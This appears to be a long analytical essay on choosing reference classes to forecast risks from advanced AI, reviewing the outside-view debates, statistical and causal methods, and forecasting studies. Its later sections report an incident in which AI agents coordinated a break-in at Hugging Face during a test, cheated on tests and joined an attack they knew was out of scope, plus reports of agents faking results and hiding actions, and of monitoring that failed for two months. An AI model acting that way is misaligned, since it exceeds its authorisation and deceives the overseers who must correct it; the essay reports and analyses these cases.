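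Another reader gave the example of meeting a bear, which seems safe if classed with land mammals but dangerous if classed with carnivorous predators. taw replied that most carnivores are insects and other tiny creatures, which would make predators an even safer class than land mammals, and suggested "animals bigger than me" instead. Others then argued about leopards and hippopotamuses. Everyone already knows that bears are dangerous and can reject any class that implies otherwise, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about advanced AI.

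People can't always examine the thing itself. One commenter gave the example of a school pupil who can't check how many protons a gold atom has, and so has to judge the people who tell him. taw went further and claimed that even a fairly bad outside view is far more reliable than the best inside view people can realistically produce. Hanson suggested testing such claims by collecting past disputes, recording what each style of reasoning had implied at the time, and counting how often each was right. This seems the most useful proposal in the discussion, because it would replace general claims about the two views with a record of how each has performed.

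The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, usually AI, transforms the world very quickly. In 2010 taw classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said that such beliefs had a success rate of 0%, but gave no list of them to support the figure. Some readers objected that the industrial revolution had brought a new world. Yudkowsky put taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, said that class also had a success rate of zero, and challenged taw to reply.

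His essay *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* followed soon afterwards. In it he says that if he had to play, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which humans began to design things that evolution had not. People who expected the world to go on much as before would have been badly wrong both times. He then explains why he dislikes the game. Whatever happens, someone will be able to name a class that it fits:

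| What happens | What people can say afterwards | Who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system improves itself very rapidly | It was like the origin of life | Yudkowsky |
| Growth accelerates across the whole economy | It was like the invention of farming | Hanson |
| Nothing much | It was like the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel | taw |

No outcome in the table counts against the method, because someone who can choose the class afterwards can always find one that would have given the right answer. Hanson and taw each named a class in advance, so events could still show that one of them chose badly. But a single result would be little evidence about who chooses well in general, and it would come too late to help anyone prepare for AI.

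### When to trust an outside view

*“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* also gives a condition for trusting an outside view: the new case should be as similar to the past cases as they are to each other. Yudkowsky imagines a student who planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She plans to finish the next one 8 days early. A forecaster can predict that she will finish it 1 day early and ignore her reasons for thinking this time will be different. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after many similar draws.

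Taken literally, the condition is easier to meet than Yudkowsky intended, because a class can meet it if its members are dissimilar enough. The appearance of animal brains and the industrial revolution have so little in common that Hanson could say AI differs from each no more than they differ from each other. Yudkowsky rules this out by also requiring similar forces to be at work in every case. This second requirement excludes Hanson's class, but people who disagree about AI also disagree about which forces matter, so it leads back to the original disagreement.

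The condition can also become an excuse. In *The Outside View’s Domain*, an earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, a speaker says that seeing many humans sleep for eight hours is good evidence about another human but weaker evidence about a cat. A second speaker asks whether software managers won't then claim that their project is as different from other projects as a cat is from a human. The first answers that such managers are fools and nothing can be done about it. But a company could compare the managers' forecasts with the dates on which their projects finished. Nobody can yet check a forecast of AI's long-run effects this way.

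Hanson thought the charge of halting the conversation was unfair, because he had spent more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people and his case had never rested only on projecting the next jump in growth. Yudkowsky accepted that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but objected to a 2008 post. In it, Hanson told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception, and said that inside views let people show off what they know.

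Hanson also rejected the sharp division between the two views. He described a continuum from the outside view, which uses familiar surface features and short chains of inference, to the inside view, which uses internal features and longer chains. He argued that abstractions should be judged by how well grounded they are. Yudkowsky asked what should happen after someone says that her abstractions are closer to the surface and her class is therefore better. He suggested listing the past events without their labels and seeing how much they still implied about AI. Hanson suggested openly discussing what each abstraction leaves out and how well it had worked when other people used it.

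Yudkowsky did not object to that. The two proposals are compatible, so by the end both sides had nearly agreed on a procedure. They still disagreed about the result, because Yudkowsky thought that once the labels were gone, farming would provide very little evidence about self-improving AI.

### Ending the game with an explanation

*The Outside View isn't magic* (Armstrong 2017) describes reference class tennis as a dispute over whether a given example belongs in the class. Armstrong compares it to politics, where people credit every good thing to their own side. He thinks the dispute stops once someone has a good explanation of what is going on.

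For example, a minister who rewards schools for higher test scores may find that scores rise and learning doesn't. Because a school can raise its scores without teaching more, people can understand this risk without settling whether schools are like factories in a command economy, where similar schemes failed. The same reasoning explains why a central bank, by contrast, can safely base policy on national output. No single factory gains enough from falsifying its sales to justify the effort.

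People share no such explanation for AI. Armstrong argues that each transition in Hanson's series has its own local causes, so the pattern across them may be a coincidence. A reader replied that changes in how innovations spread might explain the last three. Armstrong asked whether new documents about the industrial revolution would change anyone's view of the agricultural one, and the reader said that a large enough collection might. They didn't agree, but they had moved from arguing about whether farming is "like" AI to discussing what caused farming to spread, which historians can investigate.

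Armstrong makes an exception for outside views about human bias, which he thinks can hold across very different periods. For most of history, doctors were educated and authoritative but useless, so education and authority alone are poor reasons to believe a forecaster. This supports caution about all confident predictions, including those that AI will be safe.

### Whether to drop the term

One proposed remedy is to change the language. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013) suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to avoid implying that there was only one. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Kokotajlo went further and asked people to stop using the term. Someone had told him that because nobody had ever seen human-level AI take off, people had to use the outside view to understand it. He thought this was backwards, since the method would work much better if people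 had seen many such takeoffs.

Kokotajlo had heard people use the term for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, distrusting ideas that sound weird and reporting a gut feeling. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His main complaint was that people trust these other methods because of experiments that supported reference classes. He still wanted people to use reference classes and most of the other methods, as long as they said which one they were using.

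Yudkowsky predicted in the comments that people would switch to saying "reference class forecasting" and go on picking convenient classes. Kokotajlo replied that the longer phrase at least prompts people to ask which class was chosen and why.

Another commenter questioned how serious the problem was. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments on political and economic questions. Entrants also had many classes to choose from, yet the best of them forecast well. This is good evidence that choosing a class is not always hopeless. But those questions had answers within a few years at most, and forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The commenter acknowledged that the difficulty might be far greater elsewhere.

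The same commenter thought people had neglected one class, the occasions when someone looks at current AI and concludes that it has reached insect-level intelligence. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought in 1990 that this had happened recently, and in 1998 Bostrom dated it to the 1970s. Someone who hears the claim again should therefore be slow to treat it as a sign that human-level AI is near. As with Armstrong's doctors, the cases are human judgments, so using the class doesn't require assuming that early AI systems resemble later ones.

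Later reviewers of *Taboo “Outside View”* thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. One wrote that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that the slogan had tended to make conversations worse. Another still found it useful to distinguish looking for patterns (the outside view) from looking for mechanisms (the inside view). Kokotajlo called a milder version of his advice very sensible but stood by the original. Other people had told him the slogan helped, and he suggested a poll to find out whether it did.

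### A recent exchange

The argument over Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* is a current example. They pointed out that hospitals are cautious and that self-driving cars have been slow to learn. AI Futures Project answered that doctors already used ChatGPT and that teenagers learn to drive in months. Narayanan and Kapoor also regarded chess as a special case, and *AI is Not Normal Technology* cited protein structure prediction in response.

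Each of these comparisons is reasonable, and some of them moved the argument forward. The example of the doctors led to the question of how many doctors use AI and how much, which people can measure. The comparison with teenagers drew attention to how much a system learns from each hour of experience, and that might change. The exchange made the least progress on how capable AI will become, because none of the examples could show whether future systems would be more like chess programs or self-driving cars.

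The sides have also swapped positions on whether AI has a reference class at all. In 2005, Yudkowsky, who feared AI, denied that the past offered one. Twenty years later, Narayanan and Kapoor said the same about AI risk and concluded that people should not base policy on estimates of its probability.

### Dishonesty, disagreement and ambiguity

People sometimes pick a reference class to suit what they already believe, as Yudkowsky complained, and they may not realise it. One sign is that they change the class when the count of outcomes contradicts their belief, or use one kind of class for AI and another for a similar question. They can partly guard against this by writing down what will count as a case before they look at the outcomes.

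Hanson and Yudkowsky would still have disagreed if each had written down a reference class in advance, because they would have written down different ones. Hanson published his growth modes in 1998, ten years before the blog debate, and didn't choose them to win it. Yudkowsky had a worked-out view of intelligence that made the origin of life seem a closer comparison than farming. They could have made progress only by examining the theories that led them to those classes.

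Some of the 2010 dispute was an honest misunderstanding, because the participants meant different things by "Singularity". taw counted beliefs in a coming new world and asked how often they came true. Hanson counted accelerations in growth and asked how large the next one would be. Yudkowsky meant an AI system that improves itself, and asked how far it would depart from everything before it. All three could be right at once, since most prophecies of a new world may fail, growth may occasionally accelerate, and a self-improving AI might still be a bigger change than farming was.

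Agreeing on the event first would have narrowed their dispute but not ended it. Hanson's figure of less than 1% and the 10% or more that he attributed to Yudkowsky were both for a single AI system suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Since the event was the same, a clearer definition would not have closed that gap.

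## Statistical rules for choosing or combining classes

Hanson and Yudkowsky's dispute would have been easier to settle if they had accepted a neutral rule for choosing a reference class. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several. These rules can work well for house prices or hospital patients, where many past cases have known outcomes, but none can pick a class for advanced AI.

### The narrowest class with enough cases

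Reichenbach's rule was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Franklin's *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010) quotes it and adds that a forecaster shouldn't narrow a class by features that make no difference. An insurer should separate smokers from non-smokers, but not people with odd house numbers from people with even ones.

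The rule works when each class sits inside the next, as with women of 60 who smoke and women of 60. The insurer keeps narrowing until she is about to run out of cases. The rule gives no answer when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, by Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert, illustrates this with a philosopher's story about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% if he is classed with the whole crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

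The figures contain a slip, because they prove that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten people paid, so one of them, Alfred, must have been both a Scout and a Canadian. If 20 people had paid, the puzzle would work as intended, and Reichenbach's rule could not choose between Scouts and Canadians.

AI is in much the same position as Alfred. If a forecaster starts with the 12 general-purpose technologies and keeps only those that could choose what to do, none remain. If she starts with newcomers that were more capable than the groups they met and keeps only those that the weaker group had built, again none remain. She has to go back to the wider classes, and she cannot use any rule about narrowness to choose among technologies, species and societies.

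Even the wider classes may be too small to be reliable. Franklin suggests checking this with a confidence interval. If 18 of 20 cars on a surveillance video went through a red light, the estimated chance that another car did so is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The list of general-purpose technologies has only 12 cases, and the emergence of human intelligence is a single case.

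### Classes that no further factor divides

The philosopher Wesley Salmon set a stricter condition, that the class be homogeneous, meaning that no way of dividing it changes the probability of the outcome. Tosses of a fair coin form a homogeneous class, because heads is as likely on Mondays as on Tuesdays. A class of 60-year-old women is not homogeneous for predicting death, because the smokers among them tend to die sooner. A forecaster who uses a homogeneous class need not worry about having missed a narrower one, since any narrower class would give the same rate.

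But Roth and Tolbert point out that nobody can confirm with limited data that a class is homogeneous, because that would mean checking every possible way to divide it. Just 20 cases can be split into two groups in 524,287 ways, and if the outcomes are mixed, many of those splits will show different rates by chance.

It is easier to show that a class fails the test than that it passes. Large mammals fail because Australia lost a far larger share of its genera than Africa did. The 111 countries in Ertan and colleagues' list also fail, because western Europeans colonised every one in the Americas but not all of the others. General-purpose technologies seem to pass when the outcome is extinction, but only because none has caused it, so every subgroup has a rate of zero however a forecaster divides the class. For a class like this, passing the test is no reason to trust the rate.

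Franklin offers a more practical version. He calls a feature relevant if it is correlated with the outcome and adds information that other features don't provide. The right class consists of the cases that share all the relevant features. In one American trial, the court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had carried on seven earlier trips through a New York airport, and it used the average for Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but nobody had reason to think this affected how much he carried.

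Franklin says the problem "unfortunately is unsolved" when too few cases share all the relevant features. He quotes an older example about Jones, who is a Texan and a philosopher. In the example, 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Any way of combining the two figures would be unreliable, so people would have to argue about whether living in Texas or doing philosophy has more effect on wealth.

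The disagreement about AI is harder still. To measure correlations, a researcher needs a table that gives the same features for every case, such as the age, floor area and number of bedrooms of each house. She could not fill in one table for mammoths, railways and the Aztec Empire, because features that some of these cases have, such as a breeding rate or a record of treaties, do not exist for others.

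### Trading fit against complexity

Lawyers also play "reference class tennis", with each side proposing a class that helps its case. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants her background risk to look low, so she compares herself with women under 50 who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant compares her with smokers. Lawyers propose only plausible classes because they know a jury wouldn't take seriously a class such as women who eat sushi and carry blue handbags. If the class were defined by everything known about the woman, she would be its only member.

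Cheng treats the choice of a reference class as model selection, the statistical problem of deciding how complicated a model should be. Suppose a researcher plots students' grades against the hours they study. A straight line may miss a real bend in the relationship. A very wiggly curve can pass close to every point but will predict new students badly, because it fits accidents in the data. Similarly, a reference class that is too broad misses real differences between cases, and one that is too narrow reflects accidents in the few cases it contains.

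Statisticians have formulas for balancing fit against complexity. A forecaster can apply the best known, the Akaike criterion, to the list of colonised countries. For each way of dividing the list, she calculates the logarithm of the probability that its rates give to the actual outcomes. This number is higher when the rates fit better. She then subtracts 1 for every rate she estimated and chooses the division with the highest score.

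| Division of the 111 countries | Share colonised | Fit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class | 83% | −50.8 | −51.8 |
| The Americas; everywhere else | 100%; 78% | −45.4 | −47.4 |
| The Americas; Asia and Africa; the other five | 100%; 77%; 100% | −44.1 | −47.1 |

Separating the Americas clearly improves the score. Separating the last five countries improves it only slightly, and would lower it under another standard formula, the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts about 2.4 per rate for a list of this length. The choice of formula hardly matters here, since it changes the estimate for an African country by one percentage point. Both formulas treat the countries as independent cases, although one conquest sometimes accounts for several of them.

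Franklin accepts that such formulas give reasonable results but doubts that models predict well because they are simple. Physicists often find simple laws, but economists have less reason to expect them. Some good methods use complicated curves and only require them to be smooth. Statisticians can set the amount of smoothing by leaving out one data point at a time and checking how well the others predict it.

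These rules can't be used to compare the main classes for AI. The three divisions in the table are comparable because they are all scored on the same 111 outcomes. The records of large mammals and of technologies describe different events, so a better score for one would not be evidence against the other. A forecaster could leave out one country and predict its outcome from the rest, but success would show only that countries resemble each other, not that AI resembles them.

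Cheng says that nobody knows how to find the best possible model, and that his method solves the problem only in court, where a jury just has to decide which side's class is better. The sides in the dispute over AI also propose rival classes, but they lack the kind of data a court can use, such as what happened to thousands of other patients.

### Many predictions and single events

Roth and Tolbert prove a more encouraging result for people who make many predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two computer models that estimate each patient's chance of being readmitted. Both have passed every check so far, but they differ by more than 5 percentage points for at least 5% of patients. The hospital can use the disagreement itself as a new reference class:

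1. It collects the patients about whom the models disagree and separates those for whom model A gives the higher figure from those for whom model B does. It takes the larger group.
2. It compares each model's average prediction for this group with the share who were actually readmitted. If A's average is 30%, B's is 20% and the true share is 22%, then A is badly wrong about these patients.
3. It corrects A for this group, which reduces A's overall error, and repeats the process until the models rarely disagree.

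The averages are more than 5 points apart, so they can't both be within 2.5 points of the truth. At least one model therefore has to change in every round. Each correction reduces the average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process has to end.

In one worked example, the models start with an average squared error of at most 0.1. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records would give the hospital 95% confidence that the models agree to within 5 points on 95% of patients. The number of records needed doesn't depend on how much the hospital knows about each patient. Two models that disagree widely about many people therefore can't be equally well supported by plentiful data.

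The second step fails for a single patient. If model A gives her a 30% chance of readmission and model B gives her 20%, both models are compatible with what happens, whether or not she is readmitted. The same is true of two forecasters who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and 3%. A single outcome would somewhat favour one of them, but it could not show that either number was right.

More information about AI can't make up for the shortage of cases like advanced AI. Roth and Tolbert's method could expose bad models if forecasters made enough predictions about smaller matters, such as how quickly firms adopt AI agents or how often those agents exceed their instructions. But a forecaster could be right about adoption for years without learning whether people would keep control of a much more capable system.

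### Using several classes at once

Forecasters who can't justify choosing a single reference class often use several. They weight each class by how relevant it seems, combine the results, and then adjust for anything they know about the particular case. In *Multitudinous outside views*, Manheim recommends consulting many models.

People gradually learn from experience how much to trust restaurant reviews. Nobody has comparable feedback on reference classes for AI, so forecasters end up with the weights they chose at the start. Even with fixed weights, choosing between an arithmetic and a geometric mean can change the answer a hundredfold, as it did for Freitas-Groff.

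The weights can also mean different things. Some statistical methods assume that exactly one model is correct and gradually shift all the weight to the best predictor. Others allow a blend, and can do better when no single model is right. AI might well need a blend, since it could spread through offices as computers did and compete for resources as an arriving species does. A forecaster who gives electricity a 60% weight should say whether she means a 60% chance that AI is just like electricity or that AI resembles electricity in 60% of the ways that matter. She can multiply and add probabilities under the first reading, but it is unclear what calculation the second would justify.

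Manheim himself came to doubt weighting when readers questioned him. One reader suggested weighting the classes but noted that the list of possible classes has no clear limit, so nobody can set a sensible prior over it. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing, but that forecasters first need a useful model of how the outcome arises.

Manheim's example was the share price of the carmaker Tesla. In 2020 it stood at $1,800, though it had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of the previous year. Past prices were therefore a poor reference class, and so were other car companies. But if share prices move roughly at random from their present level, a forecaster should look at the size of past movements instead. Manheim recalled that in forecasting tournaments he used the range of prices implied by the options market and did far better than people who built their own models. We have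 only his recollection for this, but it illustrates how an agreed model of how something changes can make choosing a class much easier. Advanced AI has no such model, and a betting market on human extinction would be little help, because nobody who bet on extinction could collect if it happened.

### Experiments with analogies and comparison classes

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tested whether systematic comparison with past cases improves forecasts. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their unaided judgment were right 32% of the time. Others described similar past conflicts, rated how similar they were, and matched their outcomes to the possible outcomes of the conflict they were forecasting. An administrator then derived forecasts from these answers, and 46% of them were right. This rose to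 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other experts did not improve accuracy.

These are substantial gains from a low starting point. Guessing at random would be right 28% of the time, according to innovations report's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, which describes related work by the same researchers. But the 60% may partly reflect who qualified for that group, since experts with direct experience of a similar conflict probably know more about conflicts in general.

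Using an administrator is a good safeguard against reference class tennis, because an expert who names a case can't then ignore its outcome. But she can still name only the cases she likes, and her confidence isn't a reliable sign that she has chosen well. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 forecasts made with high confidence were right 28% of the time, while 35 made with low confidence were right 41% of the time. It also mentions an earlier study in which having people role-play the conflicts reduced error by 47%. By comparison, moving from 32% to 46% correct reduces error by about 21%. These two reductions come from different studies, but they suggest that imitating how the parties interact can be at least as useful as finding similar cases.

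The largest test was the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reviews the results. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions about world politics, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organisers gave some randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training, which covered comparison classes and base rates but also common biases, statistical models and averaging opinions.

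The trained volunteers were more accurate in all four years. They also made more forecasts per question, so extra effort may explain some of the benefit, though the training seems to have had a direct effect too. Because volunteers were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that the course as a whole helped, but it doesn't show which part was responsible. To find out, the researchers asked trained volunteers which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Only the use of comparison classes was significantly and positively correlated with accuracy. This is weaker evidence, because volunteers chose when to use comparison classes and may have done so on questions where a good class was easy to find.

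The tournament's questions were very unlike questions about an AI catastrophe. Most concerned events more than a month and less than a year away, whereas forecasts of AI risk often run to 2100. The organisers also picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, and the median forecasts of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament were well below that range. Political crises, unlike advanced AI, also have many predecessors. Experts could likewise recall conflicts similar to the ones Green and Armstrong used.

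Kokotajlo acknowledges that the tournament provides no direct evidence about long-range forecasts of AI. He still recommends using the outside view far more than people naturally would, because volunteers who did well on one kind of political question tended to do well on others. That makes it plausible that good forecasting habits carry over to new subjects. But this evidence doesn't help a forecaster choose between reference classes such as mammoths and electric motors.

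### Probabilities without a reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar cases, derive the figure from a reliable theory or point to her record of good judgment. For asteroids, scientists combine the first two. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI lacks a suitable reference class, and they see no theory of similar quality that could make up for that lack.

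They also argue that a good forecasting record would not show that someone can judge very small risks. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same unless it is below 1%, in which case she says 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another. The exact numbers depend on these assumptions, but skill at predicting elections or wars is still poor evidence that someone can distinguish a 1% risk of extinction from a much smaller one.

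Scott Alexander defends giving probabilities to unique events in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. People already say that a Mars landing by 2050 is "unlikely" or "very unlikely", and a percentage conveys the same kind of judgment more precisely. A percentage does not have to imply much knowledge. Someone can give heads a 50% chance because she knows the coin is fair, or because she knows it is biased but not which way. Skilled forecasters' probabilities can be useful even when they are not based on repeated experiments, because about 17% of the events they call 17% likely happen. An oil trader who relied on such forecasts would make better decisions than one who picked numbers at random.

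Alexander writes that someone with no knowledge should put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and that people object to this figure because they know quite a lot. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which argues for a low number, but AI seems more dangerous than a new way to crack walnuts, so Alexander can't simply count technologies and treat AI as typical. The 50% is also questionable because it comes from dividing the future into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Someone who divides it into extinction, survival without control and survival with control could just as well give each a third, which would put the chance of extinction or loss of control at two thirds. Choosing how to divide the possibilities raises much the same difficulty as choosing a reference class.

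Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Alexander less than their titles suggest. They say they largely agree that nothing is wrong in principle with giving a probability to a unique event. They object that present estimates for AI lack good evidence, and they argue that a government needs a justification it can explain before it restricts what people may do. Alexander shows that a number can express an opinion clearly, but a clear opinion is not enough to justify a burdensome law.

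Governments still have to decide what to do, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risks and would be worthwhile even if the danger were negligible. A reader replied that governments should also ask whether their policies would be adequate if the danger were high. The same reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. Some precautions pass both tests. But a restriction that would be justified at a 5% risk and not at 0.01% fails the first, and a government that rejects it is relying on a rough judgment of the probability, even if it never states one.

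## Causal similarity: comparing AI with each class feature by feature

Statistical rules for choosing a reference class are based on how often an outcome occurred. A forecaster can also ask why it occurred and whether the same causes are present in AI. She would then choose a class for its causal similarity, meaning that AI shares the factors that produced the past outcome, and ignore superficial similarities. Research on analogy supports this approach but also suggests that a good comparison can show only that a catastrophe is worth taking seriously, not how probable it is.

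### From shared features to shared causes

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner argues that analogies carry over relations between things rather than the attributes of each thing. People say that a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but a square battery wouldn't weaken the comparison. She also argues that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. When they compare an atom with the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets but not the fact that it is hotter, because the difference in mass helps to explain the orbits and the difference in heat doesn't.

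Factory owners had to reorganise production before electric motors raised output much. By this standard, that history is relevant if firms also have to reorganise around AI, but the fact that AI and electric light both reach homes through cables is not.

Gentner's theory explains how people interpret analogies, but it is a less reliable guide to which ones they should believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because cold makes life harder. A forecaster therefore has to know whether a shared feature promotes or hinders the outcome.

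The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, turns this requirement into a test in *Norton's material theory of analogy* (2020). Anyone proposing an analogy must first state how the features of the past case are connected with its outcome. The features essential to this connection are the critical factors. The analogy passes if at least one critical factor is known to be present in the new case and none is known to be absent.

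Under this test, a factor that nobody has checked doesn't count against the analogy, so passing means only that the conclusion deserves investigation. For example, some nineteenth-century physicists compared glowing hydrogen with a vibrating tuning fork and expected the frequencies of its light to form whole-number ratios. The idea was plausible at the time but turned out to be wrong.

### A procedure for AI

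A forecaster can apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

1. She names the outcome, because a class can be a good guide to one outcome and a poor guide to another.
2. She says what produced that outcome in the past, and checks her explanation against cases where the supposed cause was missing.
3. She asks whether AI has each cause, and what observations would show this.
4. If AI clearly lacks a critical factor, she drops the class for that outcome. Otherwise she keeps it as a serious possibility and, where she can, recounts the base rate using only the cases most like AI.

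If firms have to reorganise around AI as they did around electricity, general-purpose technologies remain a useful reference class for forecasting the speed of economic change. But they are a poor guide to whether people will keep control, because AI agents, unlike electric motors, can choose between courses of action.

The table compares the classes on six features that help explain why harm did or did not occur in past cases. Each entry describes the new or stronger party.

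| Feature | Technologies | Industrial revolution | More capable species | Unequal societies | Human intelligence | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has goals of its own | No | Only owners and states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Shaped by its makers | Yes | Yes, the machines | No | No | By natural selection, without foresight | Yes, imperfectly |
| Depends on people or the weaker side | Completely | Owners needed workers | Rarely | For allies, food and labour | Does not apply | Almost completely |
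| Competes for the same resources | Little | Land and jobs | Land and prey | Land, labour and trade | Does not apply | Electricity, land and jobs, through its owners |
| Changes faster than others adapt | Sometimes | Wages lagged for about 60 years | Yes, for large animals | Often | Much faster than genes | Some signs |
| Acts together | No | Firms and armies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in one large incident |

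AI resembles technologies in that it depends on people and has makers who shape it. AI systems are more like colonising societies in their ability to act together. No class matches AI on every feature, and most of AI's features could change.

### Acting together and having goals

The best evidence on these two features comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that lasted several days. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents worked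 together to cheat on their tests, and Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* (2026), a Greek news report, says that 688 took part in the attack. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

This is strong evidence that AI agents can act together without being told to. It doesn't show that systems built by rival companies would cooperate, which matters because Siam and Ethiopia stayed independent partly by playing rival powers off against each other.

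The evidence about goals is more mixed. Newsbeast reports that many agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their test, and nearly all of those took part anyway. Mother Jones adds that some gave up their own results to help the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was only trying to pass its own test. On the other hand, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task, and in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, OpenAI says its models were pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal". The agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and a researcher at Palisade Research told Newsbeast this might mean the problem goes deeper.

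Software can cause unplanned damage without having goals. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, gives the example of the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that copied itself to about 6,000 computers within a day, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time. The worm only repeated its instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents divided up work and changed their plans as they learned more. Their behavior shows that they pursued a goal flexibly, but not that the goal would outlast the test. There would be better evidence of lasting goals if agents kept pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks, even when nothing in their instructions called for it and it lowered their scores.

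An AI system that single-mindedly pursued an assigned goal could do as much harm as one pursuing a goal of its own. Miners who drove gorillas out of their habitat wanted metal, and the gorillas would have been no better off if the miners had only been following a company's orders. The harm seems to come mainly from pursuing an aim that conflicts with other people's interests and not stopping when they object.

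### What developers can shape

Developers can train an AI system to behave as intended (alignment) or restrict and monitor it from outside (control).

Alignment training has made AI systems useful enough to sell, but it hasn't made them reliably respect limits. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a METR report from May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some faked results or tried to hide what they had done. The report drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the problem isn't confined to one company. But a forecaster can't estimate a failure rate from the 44 incidents without knowing how many tasks the agents performed.

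OpenAI ran its agents with reduced safeguards because it thought it had isolated them, so the Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence about products people ordinarily use. It is still a bad sign that so few agents refused after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. They had apparently learned in training to recognise limits but not to respect them.

OpenAI's control over its agents failed at first but worked later. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents broke into several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing. Once OpenAI knew, it slowed some of its research and strengthened its monitoring, as Mother Jones reports, and in August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* adds that OpenAI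 planned changes to its research infrastructure and testing.

So OpenAI could still stop its systems, but only after people noticed what was happening. That ability is a large difference from any colonial conquest. Outsiders also know less about the two months than about the attack. OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to one week of activity.

### Dependence, resources and speed

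AI systems still depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres, which is one of the best reasons not to compare them with a conquering species. The dependence would be weaker if agents could keep themselves running on computers without authorisation, or if automated factories could build and install new hardware without workers.

But depending on some people doesn't prevent a newcomer from taking control of others. Spain ended up ruling Mexico even though Cortés had relied on Tlaxcala. An AI system might likewise need only one company or government to keep it running.

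Competition between AI systems and people for resources is limited so far. Data centres use land and electricity that other people could use, but companies buy both and decide how to use them. The comparison with animals would be closer if AI systems controlled large budgets and bought land and power for purposes that people had not chosen.

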